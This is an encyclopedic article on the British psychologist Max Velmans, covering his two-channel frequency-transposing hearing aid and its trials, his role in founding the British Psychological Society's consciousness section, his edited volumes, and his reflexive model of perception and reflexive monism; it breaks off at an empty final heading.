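# Max Velmans: career, books and part in building consciousness studies

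## From electrical engineering to psychology: the hearing aid that became a doctorate

Max Velmans (born 1942) is a British psychologist and emeritus professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, where he started teaching in 1969. He trained first as an electrical engineer and later earned a doctorate in psychology for work on a hearing aid. He is best known for reflexive monism, the theory that the universe is one kind of thing that can appear both physically and as experience, and for editing several of the standard collections on consciousness.

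Velmans is interested in phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. When a bird sings, a microphone and a person both respond to the sound, but most people assume that only the person experiences it.

### Sydney and London

Velmans's own memory is the main source for his early life, and he was writing about fifty years after the events. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Consciousness*, a 2017 selection of his papers, he recalls that at fifteen he was already taken with idealism, the doctrine that the world exists only while someone perceives it. He took this to mean that the world behind his back was not there, and tried to spin round quickly enough to see that it was missing.

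Velmans chose electrical engineering at the University of Sydney because boys who were good at mathematics and physics went into the hard sciences, and because the American space programme appealed to him. From the second year he found much of the course abstract and remote from conscious life, and he read psychology and philosophy in his spare time. His final-year thesis, in 1963, combined these interests with engineering. It was about how new electronic control systems could help to create minds in machines, and it drew on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and early machine intelligence.

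According to functionalism, mind and consciousness are nothing more than certain ways of functioning. Pain, for example, would be whatever inner state results from injury and makes a creature wince and avoid the cause. In the computational form of the view, a computer running the right program would have a mind just as a brain does, whatever the computer was made of. Velmans became a critic of functionalism. His Goldsmiths staff profile, *Professor Max Velmans*, lists a 2022 article in which he argues that functional theories can describe many features of experience but cannot account for its existence.

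After graduating he joined the electronics laboratory of EMAIL Ltd, a large Australasian engineering company, and designed circuits for household and light engineering products. Six months later the company moved him to its new information technology department. He worked there as a systems analyst, finding ways to run business and industrial systems on an IBM computer with 16Kb of memory and punched cards for input. He studied for a psychology degree in the evenings.

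Psychology in Sydney was firmly behaviourist at the time. Behaviourism limited psychology to the study of observable behaviour. A behaviourist could study how often a hungry rat presses a lever, and what makes it press more often, but not what the hunger feels like. According to Velmans, only one tutor mentioned consciousness, and that tutor held that it did not exist.

He kept up the classes for two years, then took a boat to Europe, and in August 1966 he decided on London. He knew nothing about British entrance requirements. Joan Reeves, Reader in Psychology at Bedford College, University of London, accepted him for a qualifying year based on his engineering degree and two years of psychology. By 1967 he was ready to choose a research topic. Colin Cherry, the head of electrical engineering at Imperial College and a pioneer in the study of selective attention, offered him a research post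 on human-machine interfaces in communication systems. Velmans turned it down because he thought the work was too far from consciousness, although Cherry later gave him technical advice on his circuits.

### Hearing above the human range

His own idea was to widen the senses with wearable equipment. Human eyes and ears respond to a narrower range of energy than those of many animals, and he thought that extending this range might reveal why ordinary experience has the limits it does. Infra-red or ultra-violet vision looked expensive. Hearing was easier to extend because engineers could already use a method called heterodyning to shift a signal from one frequency to another.

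The method starts with a mixer, a circuit that combines two signals in a nonlinear way and in effect multiplies one by the other. Multiplying two pure tones, of frequencies f₁ and f₂, gives two new tones:

cos(2πf₁t) × cos(2πf₂t) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) + ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t)

The frequency of one of the new tones is the difference between the two original frequencies, and that of the other is their sum. If an animal makes a sound at 30 kHz, or 30,000 vibrations a second, people can't hear it because human hearing stops at about 20 kHz. Mixing the sound with a steady 20 kHz tone produces new tones at 10 kHz and 50 kHz. A filter removes the 50 kHz tone, an amplifier strengthens the 10 kHz one, and the wearer hears it through earphones.

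Real sounds have many frequency components, and each drops by 20 kHz. Components at 30, 31 and 33 kHz become 10, 11 and 13 kHz, so the gaps between them stay the same but their ratios change. Musical intervals are ratios, which helps explain why Velmans found that music sounded strange, or "ghostly" in his word, when he lowered its frequencies.

With £200 from Bedford College and a microphone that picked up sounds as high as 40 kHz, Velmans built a portable transposer. He carried it around Regent's Park, the streets of London and the college's animal laboratory. Wind and running water sounded much as usual, but birdsong had far more texture than it does to the unaided ear. In the laboratory he heard a shriek, while a fellow student noticed only a gerbil thumping its back feet in fear. The gerbil was also screaming at around 30 kHz.

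Finds like this were rare, so he concluded that human hearing covers the range it does because most sounds useful to human life fall within it. A few months of informal listening with a microphone of limited sensitivity is weak evidence for such a general claim, and he did not expect the work to earn him a PhD.

### A hearing aid with two channels

The transposer had a practical use as an aid for deaf people. In conductive deafness, a fault in the middle ear weakens incoming sound, and a louder signal can make up for the loss. Sensory-neural deafness comes from damage to the inner ear or the auditory nerve, and it typically removes hearing at high frequencies. Ordinary amplification fails here because the nerve circuits that should detect those frequencies no longer work. Vowels tend to remain audible because they carry most of their energy at low frequencies, but consonants such as s, sh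 and t depend on high-frequency noise. A listener who can't hear that noise struggles to tell "sip" from "ship" or "tip".

In his doctoral thesis, *A new frequency transposition device for the deaf*, Velmans (1972) proposed a Frequency REcoding Device, or FRED, with two channels. The first amplifies speech normally, without shifting the vowels. The second selects the band above 4 kHz, where vowels have almost no energy, lowers every component by 4 kHz and adds the result to the first channel. Consonant noise at 4.5 kHz is therefore lowered to 0.5 kHz, within the range of someone who hears nothing above 1 kHz. To make the shift, the circuit mixes the speech with a radio-frequency tone, filters out all but the wanted band, then mixes that band back down with a second tone whose frequency differs from the first by 4 kHz.

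Engineers had been building transposers for some twenty years by then. The Johansson transposer, from Sweden, also moved consonants from above 4 kHz into the low range, but it folded part of the band over like a mirror image, so that a 5 kHz tone came out at zero and a 4 kHz tone at 1 kHz. Velmans's plain shift preserved the spacing between frequencies. He thought this mattered because the brain seems to handle speech differently from other sounds. Part of his evidence came from reading machines for the blind, which turned print into a code of sounds. After fifty years of experiments, the best users could follow such codes at little more than a tenth of the speed at which they understood speech. He therefore argued that a lowered consonant should still sound like speech, and that replacing it with a buzz would not be enough.

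Velmans distrusted attempts to settle the design with information theory. D. A. A. Roworth, of Standard Telephones and Cables, had estimated that speech needs about 80 bits a second, from some 40 speech sounds at a maximum of 15 a second (15 × log₂ 40 ≈ 80). In a 1971 article that he enclosed with the thesis, Velmans objected that nobody knew which units the brain uses to divide up speech, so nobody could say what to count. The measure also ignores correctness, so a child who mixes up the words "cat", "bat" and "rat", always in the same way, scores as well as one who gets them right. Roworth replied that this ignorance about the units made the estimate less accurate but did not invalidate the method.

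### What the trials found

Many earlier trials had compared deaf children before and after training with a transposer, but this method cannot separate the effect of the device from that of the lessons. Velmans ran two controlled tests. For the first, he recruited sixteen psychology students and staff with normal hearing. He simulated deafness by filtering out speech above about 900 Hz and using noise to mask any high frequencies that remained. The volunteers imitated 21 nonsense syllables without being told whether they were right. Only eight of them heard the recoded consonants. Everyone did the task twice, once with the speaker's face in view and once wearing eyepatches.

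| Speech sounds imitated correctly | Without recoding | With recoding |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency consonants, face hidden | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| High-frequency consonants, face visible | 66.5% | 79.6% |
| Other sounds, face hidden | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| Other sounds, face visible | 86.3% | 89.0% |

Recoding helped most with high-frequency consonants, as Velmans had predicted, and did no harm to the vowels. Seeing the speaker's face helped more, and alone doubled the score for the same consonants. The extra gain from recoding for high-frequency consonants over other sounds is statistically weak. Velmans reported an F ratio of 3.2, with 1 and 14 degrees of freedom, which passes the usual 5% threshold only if the test counts differences in the predicted direction alone. With the face hidden, the volunteers with recoding also took longer to answer, averaging 19.2 seconds against 12.0 seconds for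 the others.

When volunteers could not see the speaker's face, recoding speech with Velmans's device raised the share of high-frequency consonants they imitated with the correct place of articulation (where in the mouth the speaker forms the sound) from 41.3% to 62.5%. A. Risberg had found no such gain in a similar experiment with the Johansson transposer. Velmans attributed the difference to his device's preserving the spacing of frequencies, but acknowledged that the two experiments differed in other ways.

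The second test, which he published in *Language and Speech* in 1975, involved six children with sensory-neural deafness and little hearing above 1 kHz. A teacher gave each child 14 lessons of five to ten minutes in pronouncing words such as "sheet", "seat" and "cheat", seven with recoding and seven with amplification alone. Three children began with recoding and three without, and the teacher did not know about the switch. The children learned to pronounce the consonants significantly better with recoding. When they repeated words from outside the lessons, in a different voice, the advantage was consistent but small, at 8.4% for place of articulation and 5.4% for manner (the difference between a hiss and a stop, for example).

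In a picture test, where the experimenter named a word and the child pointed to the matching card, scores were instead better without recoding, by 11.8% for place and 15.2% for manner. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but Velmans took it seriously. He suggested that the children already knew these words as they sounded through an ordinary aid, and that the added consonants made them sound strange. To check, he had the teacher hold up two cards, name both, and then ask for one. The disadvantage disappeared, but average scores on this easier test were above 90% in every condition, which left little room for a difference to appear, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. One of the six children learned no new pronunciation under either condition.

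The thesis is dated October 1972, but Velmans dates the doctorate to 1974, by which time he had a permanent lectureship at Goldsmiths. The National Research Development Corporation, a public body that later became the British Technology Group, had adopted the device and applied for a British patent in 1971, with Velmans as the inventor. The Patent Office published the specification in December 1973, and the device was also patented in the United States and Japan.

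A research programme followed from about 1977 to 1987, while Velmans continued the thinking about consciousness that he had begun in early 1975. The programme included a field trial with deaf adults at several centres. The corporation, the Department of Health and Social Security and later the Medical Research Council paid for the work. According to Goldsmiths, it was exhibited at the Royal Society and featured in BBC programmes. Training with the device helped some people with sensory-neural deafness tell speech sounds apart better, and by 1988 the researchers had criteria for choosing who was likely to benefit.

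Rachel Rees and Velmans used those criteria to select eight congenitally deaf students, aged 7 to 14, and tested them without training. Their results, published in the *British Journal of Audiology* in 1993, showed that transposition significantly improved the group's discrimination of high-frequency consonants. This was encouraging for everyday use because most people who wear hearing aids get no formal training with them. However, the result cannot be generalized to all deaf children, because the researchers chose students they expected to benefit.

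Trials of other frequency-lowering aids have also had uneven results. *Improvements in Speech Perception With Use of the AVR TranSonic Frequency-Transposing Hearing Aid* reports on five adults who wore a transposing aid for about twelve weeks. Four did better on at least one test than with their own aids, but their pattern of errors suggested that most of the improvement came from how the new aid handled low frequencies, and little from transposition. In *Frequency-compression outcomes in listeners with steeply sloping audiograms*, Simpson, Hersbach and McDermott tested seven listeners, whose hearing fell away sharply at high frequencies, with an aid that lowered and amplified frequencies above 1.6 kHz. On average, the listeners understood speech in quiet no better than with a conventional aid. A 2017 Hearing Review article about a Widex product credits Widex with the first commercially successful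 frequency-lowering device, in 2006.

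## Building the field: a university course, a professional section and the edited volumes

Velmans did his hearing aid research while teaching at Goldsmiths, where he had taken a permanent post in the psychology department when it was new. He taught perception, attention, memory and psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. He stayed until 2006, when he became emeritus professor.

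### Teaching a subject without a field

Consciousness studies did not exist as a field in 1975, when Velmans began working out his own ideas about consciousness. He recalls that psychologists had largely banned the subject for more than fifty years. The exceptions he knew of were scattered theoretical writings, such as two chapters in a 1962 textbook by the American psychologist George Miller. Other psychologists were returning to the subject at about the same time as Velmans. George Mandler, for example, published the chapter "Consciousness: Respectable, Useful, and Probably Necessary" in 1975.

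Velmans's undergraduate course, "The Psychology of Consciousness", was among the earliest on the subject at a British university. He says he developed it over some 33 years, while another account gives 25 years of teaching. Counted back from 2006, the 33 years would start in 1973, two years before he started thinking about consciousness systematically, and the 25 years in 1981. The 33 years may include related teaching from before the course had its own title, or some teaching after he retired.

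Velmans was a Fulbright Scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984, and later a visiting professor at the University of Westminster. From 2007 to 2014 he was visiting professor of consciousness studies at the University of Plymouth. The Indian Council of Philosophical Research, a government body, made him a National Visiting Professor for 2010–2011. He became a Fellow of the British Psychological Society in 1997 and of the Academy of Social Sciences in 2011.

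According to Goldsmiths, Velmans has given more than 150 invited papers, about 120 of them keynote or plenary talks. He was the first of eight listed authors on the British Psychological Society's 2004 guidelines on ethical approval for research. From 2006 he ran the Totnes Consciousness Café, a monthly meeting in Devon with visiting speakers.

### The British Psychological Society section

The British Psychological Society is the main professional association for psychologists in the United Kingdom. Its Divisions are for members of a particular profession, such as clinical psychologists, while its Sections are for members who share an interest in one kind of psychology, whatever their job. The Society set up the first Sections shortly before 1924. According to the Society's *Minutes from the first BPS meeting*, the Sections brought in members and money while keeping general and academic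 psychology at the centre of the organisation and specialist interests on the periphery.

The founders of the consciousness section wanted to make their subject more central. Stevens (1997) explains in *Consciousness and Experiential Psychology Join the BPS* that the Society's Scientific Affairs Committee and its Council had to agree to the proposal, and that a sizeable proportion of the members had to support it before it went to a vote.

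Richard Stevens, a psychologist at the Open University, sat on the five-member steering committee that guided the process. He names John Pickering, Liz Valentine and Velmans as fellow members. The fifth was presumably Jane Henry, also of the Open University, whom Stevens calls the "propelling force" behind the idea from the start. She was unanimously elected the first chair, and the Society lists her as editor of the *Consciousness and Experiential Psychology Newsletter*. Velmans was therefore one of several founders, and Henry was the leading one.

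The committee considered calling the new body a humanistic psychology section. Humanistic psychology, the movement associated with Carl Rogers and Abraham Maslow, focuses on personal growth and feelings. The committee wanted a broader approach that also drew on neuroscience, philosophy and cognitive psychology, and several of its members did not consider themselves humanistic psychologists. They chose the name "Consciousness and Experiential Psychology", using "experiential psychology" to cover topics such as creativity, the sense of self and well-being. Stevens thought the main danger was that such a wide programme would lose coherence.

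Rowan (1997), in *Consciousness and Experience*, describes the Section's inaugural meeting, held at the Open University in Milton Keynes on 24 May 1997 and attended by about twenty people. David Marks outlined the history of psychological writing on consciousness, Stevens explained what experiential psychology might mean, Henry spoke about change and well-being, and Pickering spoke about multicultural perspectives. Velmans was not one of the four speakers. In the afternoon the group discussed what the Section might do and held its first elections. The organisers planned a conference in London that October, with the biologist and cognitive scientist Francisco Varela as the keynote speaker.

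Some biographical notes on Velmans date the Section's founding to 1994, but the evidence for 1997 is better. Stevens and Rowan both described the Section as new in 1997, and Goldsmiths and the British Psychological Society's *Member network finder* give the same founding year. The numbering of the annual meetings also implies a 1997 start, since the fifth took place in September 2001, according to the University of St Andrews' *British Psychological Society, Consciousness & Experiential Psychology section*, and the ninth in September 2005. The founders needed several rounds of approval, so they may have started their campaign in 1994, but this is a guess.

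The Society describes the Section as the first network in the modern era devoted to consciousness within a national body of professional psychologists. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the study of consciousness, because the Society had recently set up a Transpersonal Section, which deals with mystical and other experiences that seem to go beyond the ordinary self.

Velmans chaired the Section from 2003 to 2006, although *Consciousness*, Routledge's page for his 2018 collection, gives 2004 as the start. The ninth conference took place during his term, at St Anne's College, Oxford. In *Reconstructing Consciousness, Mind and Being*, Pepperell (2005) reports that it attracted psychiatrists, philosophers, physicists and healers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that the first-person perspective arises when a living system confuses itself with its internal model of itself.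 Richard Bentall argued that the boundary between psychosis and ordinary mental life is much fuzzier than psychiatry allows. The physicist Ravi Ravindra spoke about yoga, and when a delegate questioned the scientific value of his remarks, he answered that value to humanity mattered more. Stevens had been right to worry about coherence, but Pepperell thought the variety of disciplines also made the field dynamic.

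### The Science of Consciousness (1996)

Velmans did more for the field as an editor than as a committee member. By the mid-1990s psychologists had done many experiments that were relevant to consciousness, but often under other headings, such as attention, memory or brain damage. Velmans collected reviews of this work in *The Science of Consciousness*, a 207-page book of nine articles, including his own introduction and conclusion.

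Paul Caro and the mathematician Robert Seymour reviewed the volume for Times Higher Education in *How I know they are talking about me* (1996). The title refers to how people at a noisy party notice their own name from across the room. To pick out the name, the brain must already be analysing speech that the listener is not conscious of hearing. In the volume, chapters by John Kihlstrom and John Gardiner review attempts to find the boundary between this unconscious analysis and conscious experience.

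Andrew Young's chapter describes patients with brain damage who are blind on the right side of their visual field. In work by Tore Torjussen, these patients reported a whole circle when half of it fell in the blind region and half in the sighted region. They reported only a semicircle when one appeared in the sighted region alone, and nothing when one appeared in the blind region alone. The half in the blind region therefore affected what they reported when the whole circle was shown, and they were not just completing the half they could see.

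Other chapters cover the timing of conscious experience, the placebo effect, and the influence of mental imagery on the body. The range was wide for a short book, but Caro and Seymour had doubts about some of the research. They thought experiments on unconscious learning and memory were "scratching around the periphery of consciousness", and that it was hard to tell whether a volunteer was conscious of a cue. One partial solution is to ask volunteers to avoid reporting the cue. They can do this if they noticed it, but a cue they did not notice will still influence their answers. The reviewers also asked how anyone could test competing box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind against one another.

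In *Professor Max Velmans Publications*, an annotated list on the Goldsmiths website, Velmans recommends the book to undergraduates as well as researchers, but Caro and Seymour considered it a book for specialists. In May and June 1997, Velmans contributed extracts from it to an online course at the University of Arizona. In the resulting text, *Defining Consciousness* (1997), he argues that researchers often build their theories into their definitions of consciousness, so some definitions are too broad, some are too narrow, and some do not describe phenomenal consciousness at all.

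### Investigating Phenomenal Consciousness (2000)

His next collection was about methods. Scans were showing brain activity in increasing detail, and researchers needed better descriptions of experience to compare with it. If a scan shows a change halfway through a task, for instance, it helps to know whether the person felt anything change at that moment.

The book has 15 invited chapters. The first part covers brain imaging, disciplined ways of examining one's own experience, methods for exploring experience between people, and techniques from Eastern philosophy. The second part offers alternative "maps" of the field's problems and theories.

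Varela and Jonathan Shear had already published a collection on first-person methods in 1999, and the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* followed in 2002. In his introduction to the third volume of *Consciousness* (2018), Velmans lists his own book as one of several signs of renewed interest in such methods.

### The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness (2007)

Velmans edited *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness* with the philosopher Susan Schneider. Its 55 newly commissioned, peer-reviewed chapters made it much larger than his earlier collections. It covered both science and philosophy, including current brain research and dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing), so neuroscientists and philosophers could use it to learn about each other's fields. One chapter was about machine consciousness.

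Velmans describes it as the most thorough and comprehensive survey available, but he is not a neutral judge of his own book. A direct competitor, *The Cambridge Handbook of Consciousness*, edited by Philip Zelazo, Morris Moscovitch and Evan Thompson, came out in the same year.

The second edition appeared in 2017, with Schneider as first editor. Its subjects include consciousness in infants, the effects of drugs, and split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy.

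### Consciousness (2018)

Velmans selected and introduced existing work for the four-volume *Consciousness* so that readers could follow the history of the subject in one place. Velmans (2018) explains in *Major Works on Consciousness* that the publisher asked for 80 to 100 works in no more than 1,600 pages; the contents list has 89.

The first volume runs from Aristotle and Descartes through early experimental psychology to behaviourism and its critics. It includes an extract from the Miller textbook that Velmans had known in 1975. The second covers unconscious processing, attention, memory, sleep, infants and animals, and the third covers the brain, first-person methods and free will. The fourth covers less settled subjects, including the mind's effects on the body, meditation, mystical experience and psychedelic drugs. It ends with theories that do not reduce consciousness to brain activity.

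Routledge advertised the collection as canonical, but it also reflects Velmans's interests and some practical limits. Four of the 89 works are by Velmans and another seven come from the two editions of the *Companion*. One is about parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy. Velmans left out most philosophy of mind and most Eastern writing to save space, and neither Daniel Dennett nor David Chalmers, two of the best-known philosophers of consciousness, has a chapter. He also omitted two major reviews because the reprint fees were too high, one on coma and related disorders and one on the search for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness.

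### How much the field grew

For his general introduction to the collection, Velmans used Google Scholar to count articles with "consciousness" in their titles. He reports 1,470 published from 1850 to 1950, and his later figures appear to be running totals.

| End of period | Titles since 1850 | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,470 | – |
| 1960 | 2,420 | 950 |
| 1970 | 4,280 | 1,860 |
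| 1980 | 10,600 | 6,320 |
| 1990 | 15,700 | 5,100 |
| 2000 | 22,800 | 7,100 |
| 2010 | 39,300 | 16,500 |
| 2015 | 46,600 | 7,300 |

Velmans calls this growth roughly exponential. He also points out that the count misses most research on conscious experience, because the titles of such studies usually don't include the word "consciousness". About 251,000 titles from 1850 to 2015 mention pain, for example. The count also includes articles on unrelated subjects such as class consciousness, and it isn't adjusted for the overall growth of academic publishing.

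The total more than doubled in the 1970s, long before the Section or any of Velmans's collections existed. The Section and the collections may have helped to organise the field, but they cannot have started the rise in interest.

### Velmans and the other builders

Other people created the field's best-known forums. The University of Arizona began its Tucson conferences on consciousness in 1994, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* started the same year. By the time the Section first met, Stevens could cite both as evidence that the subject was growing rapidly.

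Velmans took part in these ventures but did not found them. He wrote a chapter for the proceedings of the second Tucson conference. He also published in the journal in 1995 and joined its editorial advisory board. He had earlier spoken at a London symposium of the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity. The symposium's proceedings came out in 1993, a year before the first Tucson conference, and record discussions with Dennett, the philosophers John Searle and Thomas Nagel, and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. Goldsmiths lists Ciba-sponsored events among those he organised or helped to organise.

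In 1990 Francis Crick, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed a programme of research into how the brain supports consciousness. Velmans credits their work with a major influence on the new neuroscience of consciousness and on the standing of consciousness studies in mainstream science.

Full acceptance took longer. In *Integrating Consciousness Science with Cognitive Neuroscience*, Biyu He describes three decades of effort by a relatively small group of researchers, followed by about five years of very fast growth. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation supported a three-day workshop on the subject. Velmans contributed to the earlier period mainly by collecting and explaining the research, especially for psychologists.

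The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* marked Velmans's eightieth birthday with articles in an early 2023 issue. Cardeña (2023) paid tribute to him in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Consciousness*, and Kihlstrom contributed "Four Problems of Mind and Body". Inspired by reflexive monism, Kihlstrom discussed the relation between mind and brain, automatic and controlled processes, the effects of beliefs on the body, and whether a mind could exist without a body. He concluded that psychology can advance as a science of mental life without ever explaining how the brain gives rise to conscious experience.

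These articles are good evidence that colleagues respected Velmans, but they are not independent assessments. He was an adviser to the journal, Kihlstrom had written for his 1996 book, and he had reprinted work by both men in 2018.

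## His own papers and books: from the 1991 article to reflexive monism

Velmans began to work out his own view of consciousness early in 1975, choosing to start from the research on attention that he taught at Goldsmiths instead of first searching the literature. Psychologists distinguished two kinds of analysis in the brain. Pre-attentive processing is fast and automatic, and it covers everything that reaches the senses in enough detail to judge what is important. Focal-attentive processing is slower and more detailed, and it covers only the few inputs selected by attention. Psychologists tended to call the first "preconscious" and the second "conscious".

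As a former systems analyst, Velmans noticed that models of focal-attentive processing describe only operations on information. A suitable electronic system could carry out every operation in such a model whether or not it was conscious. He wondered whether consciousness was an additional physical component, perhaps the brain's magnetic field, that made the operations more efficient. If so, engineers might be able to detect and measure it.

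A functionalist would reject this way of putting the problem, because functionalists hold that any system that functions in the right ways is conscious, without any further ingredient. Velmans was right that the models did not refer to experience, but he needed evidence to show that experience is separate from what they described.

### The 1991 article

Velmans presented the evidence in "Is human information processing conscious?", published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with other researchers' commentaries and the author's reply. He went through the stages of processing, from perception through learning and memory to speech and action, and asked whether consciousness contributed to each one.

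Some of the evidence came from experiments in which people heard a different message in each ear and repeated one aloud. In 1964 Anne Treisman gave bilingual volunteers an English passage to repeat while a French translation played in the other ear. Just over half did not recognise the translation, but volunteers with better French found it harder to ignore and often answered in a mixture of both languages. In 1973 James Lackner and Merrill Garrett found that a sentence in the unattended ear could influence how people understood an ambiguous sentence in the other. Velmans concluded that the brain can sometimes analyse whole phrases outside attention. The psychologist Geoffrey Underwood replied that single words could explain the results, and Velmans agreed that the question was still open.

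His main argument was about things that people do attend to. Suppose someone silently reads that a forest ranger will not permit visitors to enter a park without a permit. The inner voice stresses the verb "permit" on its second syllable and the noun on its first. To place the stress correctly, the brain must already have analysed the sentence's grammar and meaning. The reader is conscious of the correctly stressed words, but not of the analysis that produced them.

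In other cases, processing seems to happen without any experience of its object. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, respond correctly to things they say they do not see. Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer found that people with amnesia could learn a repeating sequence in a task that required focal attention, without reporting any pattern.

Velmans argued from such evidence that every stage of processing can in principle take place without consciousness. Focal-attentive processing usually produces experience, but the experience comes with the results, too late to help produce them. People may call a process conscious because they are aware of it or of its results. Velmans accepted both uses but denied that consciousness helps carry out the process.

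This led to what Velmans called a causal paradox. An outside observer could in principle explain everything a brain does without mentioning experience, so consciousness seems to do nothing. But to the person who has it, it seems to do nearly everything. For example, people cross the road when they see that it is clear, and anyone who ignored what they saw might be hit by a bus.

Velmans answered that the two accounts are complementary. The first-person account describes a mind as its owner experiences it, and the third-person account describes the same mind as an outside observer studies it through behaviour and the brain. A woman can truthfully say that she took an aspirin because her head hurt, and a neuroscientist could trace the same event from nerve signals to the movement of her hand. Neither account can replace the other, though everyday explanations often mix them. "The pin caused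 the pain", for example, links a pin that anyone can see to a pain that only one person feels.

In *Consciousness From a First-Person Perspective* (1991), his reply to the commentaries, Velmans proposed that an experience and the brain activity that accompanies it carry identical information in different forms. He compared them to the picture on a television screen and the magnetic code on a videotape. His proposal is a dual-aspect theory, in which the mental and the physical are two aspects of one underlying reality. The comparison is imperfect because the screen and the tape are separate objects and a machine turns the code into the picture, whereas Velmans needed the experience and the brain activity to be one process.

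### The commentaries

Nine of the 36 commentaries took Velmans to be defending epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces consciousness but consciousness has no effect on the brain. He replied that epiphenomenalism appears true only from the third-person perspective and appears false from the first.

Several critics thought that his evidence did not support even the third-person half of this claim. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, pointed out that consciousness can play a part in processing without being essential to it, just as a business degree helps some people get rich without being necessary. Mangan (1991), in *Epi-arguments for epiphenomenalism*, compared Velmans's argument to denying that people play the piano with their hands because a few can play with their feet.

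Velmans accepted the logical point but answered that, in practice, consciousness cannot enter into the processing it relates to because it comes afterwards. This timing prevents an experience from affecting the processing that produced it, but the experience might still affect what the brain does next. Steven Reznick and Philip Zelazo made a similar objection, describing consciousness as a continuous stream that could change later perceptions and responses. Velmans replied that focal-attentive processing has those later effects, not the experience that accompanies it. He was relying on his 1975 assumption that an account of the processing is complete without experience, and the experiments do not test that assumption.

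Block also offered a rival model, in which information from the brain's specialised systems must pass through consciousness before it reaches the executive system, which controls reasoning, action and reports. He noted that no blindsight patient had been reported to say, unprompted, "I somehow know that there is a cup on the left". He also suggested that the people with amnesia might have been conscious of the pattern and then forgotten it. Velmans answered that healthy young adults had also learned the pattern without being aware of it, and that blindsight patients can reach for objects they do not see. Block conceded that the evidence gave little support to any theory, including his own model.

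Mangan also objected that most of the experiments used familiar words, simple patterns or well-practised responses, whereas consciousness seems most useful when someone plans an escape from prison or composes a concerto. Velmans admitted that there was less evidence about such tasks, but argued that understanding and producing language is already among the most complex things people do.

The philosopher Georges Rey argued that if no model of the mind needs consciousness, that is a reason to stop believing consciousness exists. Velmans replied that this would mean denying the existence of love, pain and dreams, and also of the visual experiences scientists have when they read their instruments.

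### Where is a pain?

A year before the article, Velmans published "Consciousness, brain, and the physical world" in *Philosophical Psychology*. It introduced his reflexive model of perception, in which the result of perceiving an object is the object as experienced out in the world, not a picture in the head.

In *A Natural Account of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Velmans explains the model with the example of a pin stuck in a finger. The pin damages the skin, nerves carry signals to the brain, the brain represents the damage, and the person then feels pain. Dualists such as Descartes hold that the pain belongs to a mind that has no location in space. Reductionists hold that the pain is in the brain, since they take experiences to be nothing more than brain states or functions. Velmans says that it is in the finger, roughly where the pin went in. He calls the process reflexive because it starts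 at the finger and results in an experience there.

All three sides agree that the activity behind the pain is in the brain. Velmans argues that this activity causes or accompanies the pain but is not the pain itself. Anyone who attends to the pain finds it in the finger and nowhere else. An outside observer who examines the brain finds only nerve cells at work. Velmans treats seeing the same way. Someone who looks at a cat sees it across the room and has no second, cat-like picture in the head. Thoughts are the main exception, since they seem to be vaguely in the head, roughly where the processes behind them are.

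Phantom limbs make the model harder to accept, because after an amputation many people feel pain where the missing foot would be, although only air or bedding is there. Velmans thinks these cases support the model, because they show that the brain can make an experience appear to be somewhere outside the brain. He calls this perceptual projection, but he does not mean that anything physical leaves the brain. John Searle instead concludes from such cases that even an ordinary pain in the foot is in the brain, as part of the brain's image of the body.

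Both men accept that, for experiences, the appearance is the reality. Velmans applies this to where an experience is located as well as how it feels. A critic can accept that a pain feels as if it is in the foot without accepting that it is physically located there.

Velmans acknowledges that much of this is old. He lists William James, Immanuel Kant, Bertrand Russell and others who also treated the perceived world as part of experience, though they drew different conclusions.

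### *Understanding Consciousness* and reflexive monism

Velmans developed the model into a general theory in *Understanding Consciousness*, published in 2000 and revised in 2009. The first part reviews existing theories, including functionalism. The second argues from the way experience appears in everyday life, and the third presents reflexive monism.

The theory is monist because it allows only one kind of thing, which can appear physically to someone examining a brain and as experience to the person whose brain it is. It is reflexive because conscious beings are parts of the universe, so the universe experiences itself through them. A sceptic could accept this last idea as a striking way of saying that people belong to the world they perceive. It is a stronger claim only if the physical and the experienced are two aspects of one thing.

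Velmans also distinguishes the world as people perceive it from the world as physics describes it. A cat looks solid and coloured, while a physicist describes it as particles and fields. He considers both to be representations of a reality that exists whether or not anyone perceives it, a view far from the idealism that attracted him at fifteen.

Velmans argues against reductionism using a principle associated with Leibniz, that identical things must have all the same properties. A pain is sharp and seems to be in a finger, while the matching brain state is a pattern of activity in nerve cells, so he concludes that they are not identical. Reductionists reply that one thing can appear quite different when known in different ways. Velmans says something similar when he treats experience and brain activity as two aspects of one process, but unlike the reductionists, he refuses to treat the brain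 scientist's description as the more basic one.

The British Psychological Society shortlisted the book for its book of the year award in 2001 and 2002. The novelist Philip Pullman praised its clarity and elegance in *The Observer*. This recognition is better evidence that Velmans explained the subject well than that other researchers accepted his theory.

### Changing places

Velmans (1993) argued that much of psychology already studies human experience, so something must be wrong with the view that scientists can hardly study experience if it is private. He used a thought experiment, which also appears in the book, to try to show what the mistake is.

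A volunteer looks at a light while an experimenter observes both the light and the volunteer's brain. By the usual convention, the experimenter's observations are public and objective, and the volunteer's experience of the light is private and subjective. They then change places, so that the experimenter looks at the light and describes it while the volunteer observes the experimenter's brain. By the same convention, the experimenter's view of the light is now private and the volunteer's is public, even though the light looks the same to both of them as before and only their roles have changed.

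Velmans concludes that every observation is private in the sense that each observer has their own experience. Observations are public when other people in the same position can have similar experiences and agree about them. Psychology and physics therefore rest on the same kind of evidence.

The example works well for a light because two people can look at it together, but they can't change places to feel the same toothache. Velmans recognises this difference, but points out that researchers can still repeat the conditions that produce a pain and compare different people's reports. Much pain research works this way, although the comparison depends on trusting the reports.

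### Dennett and Hoche

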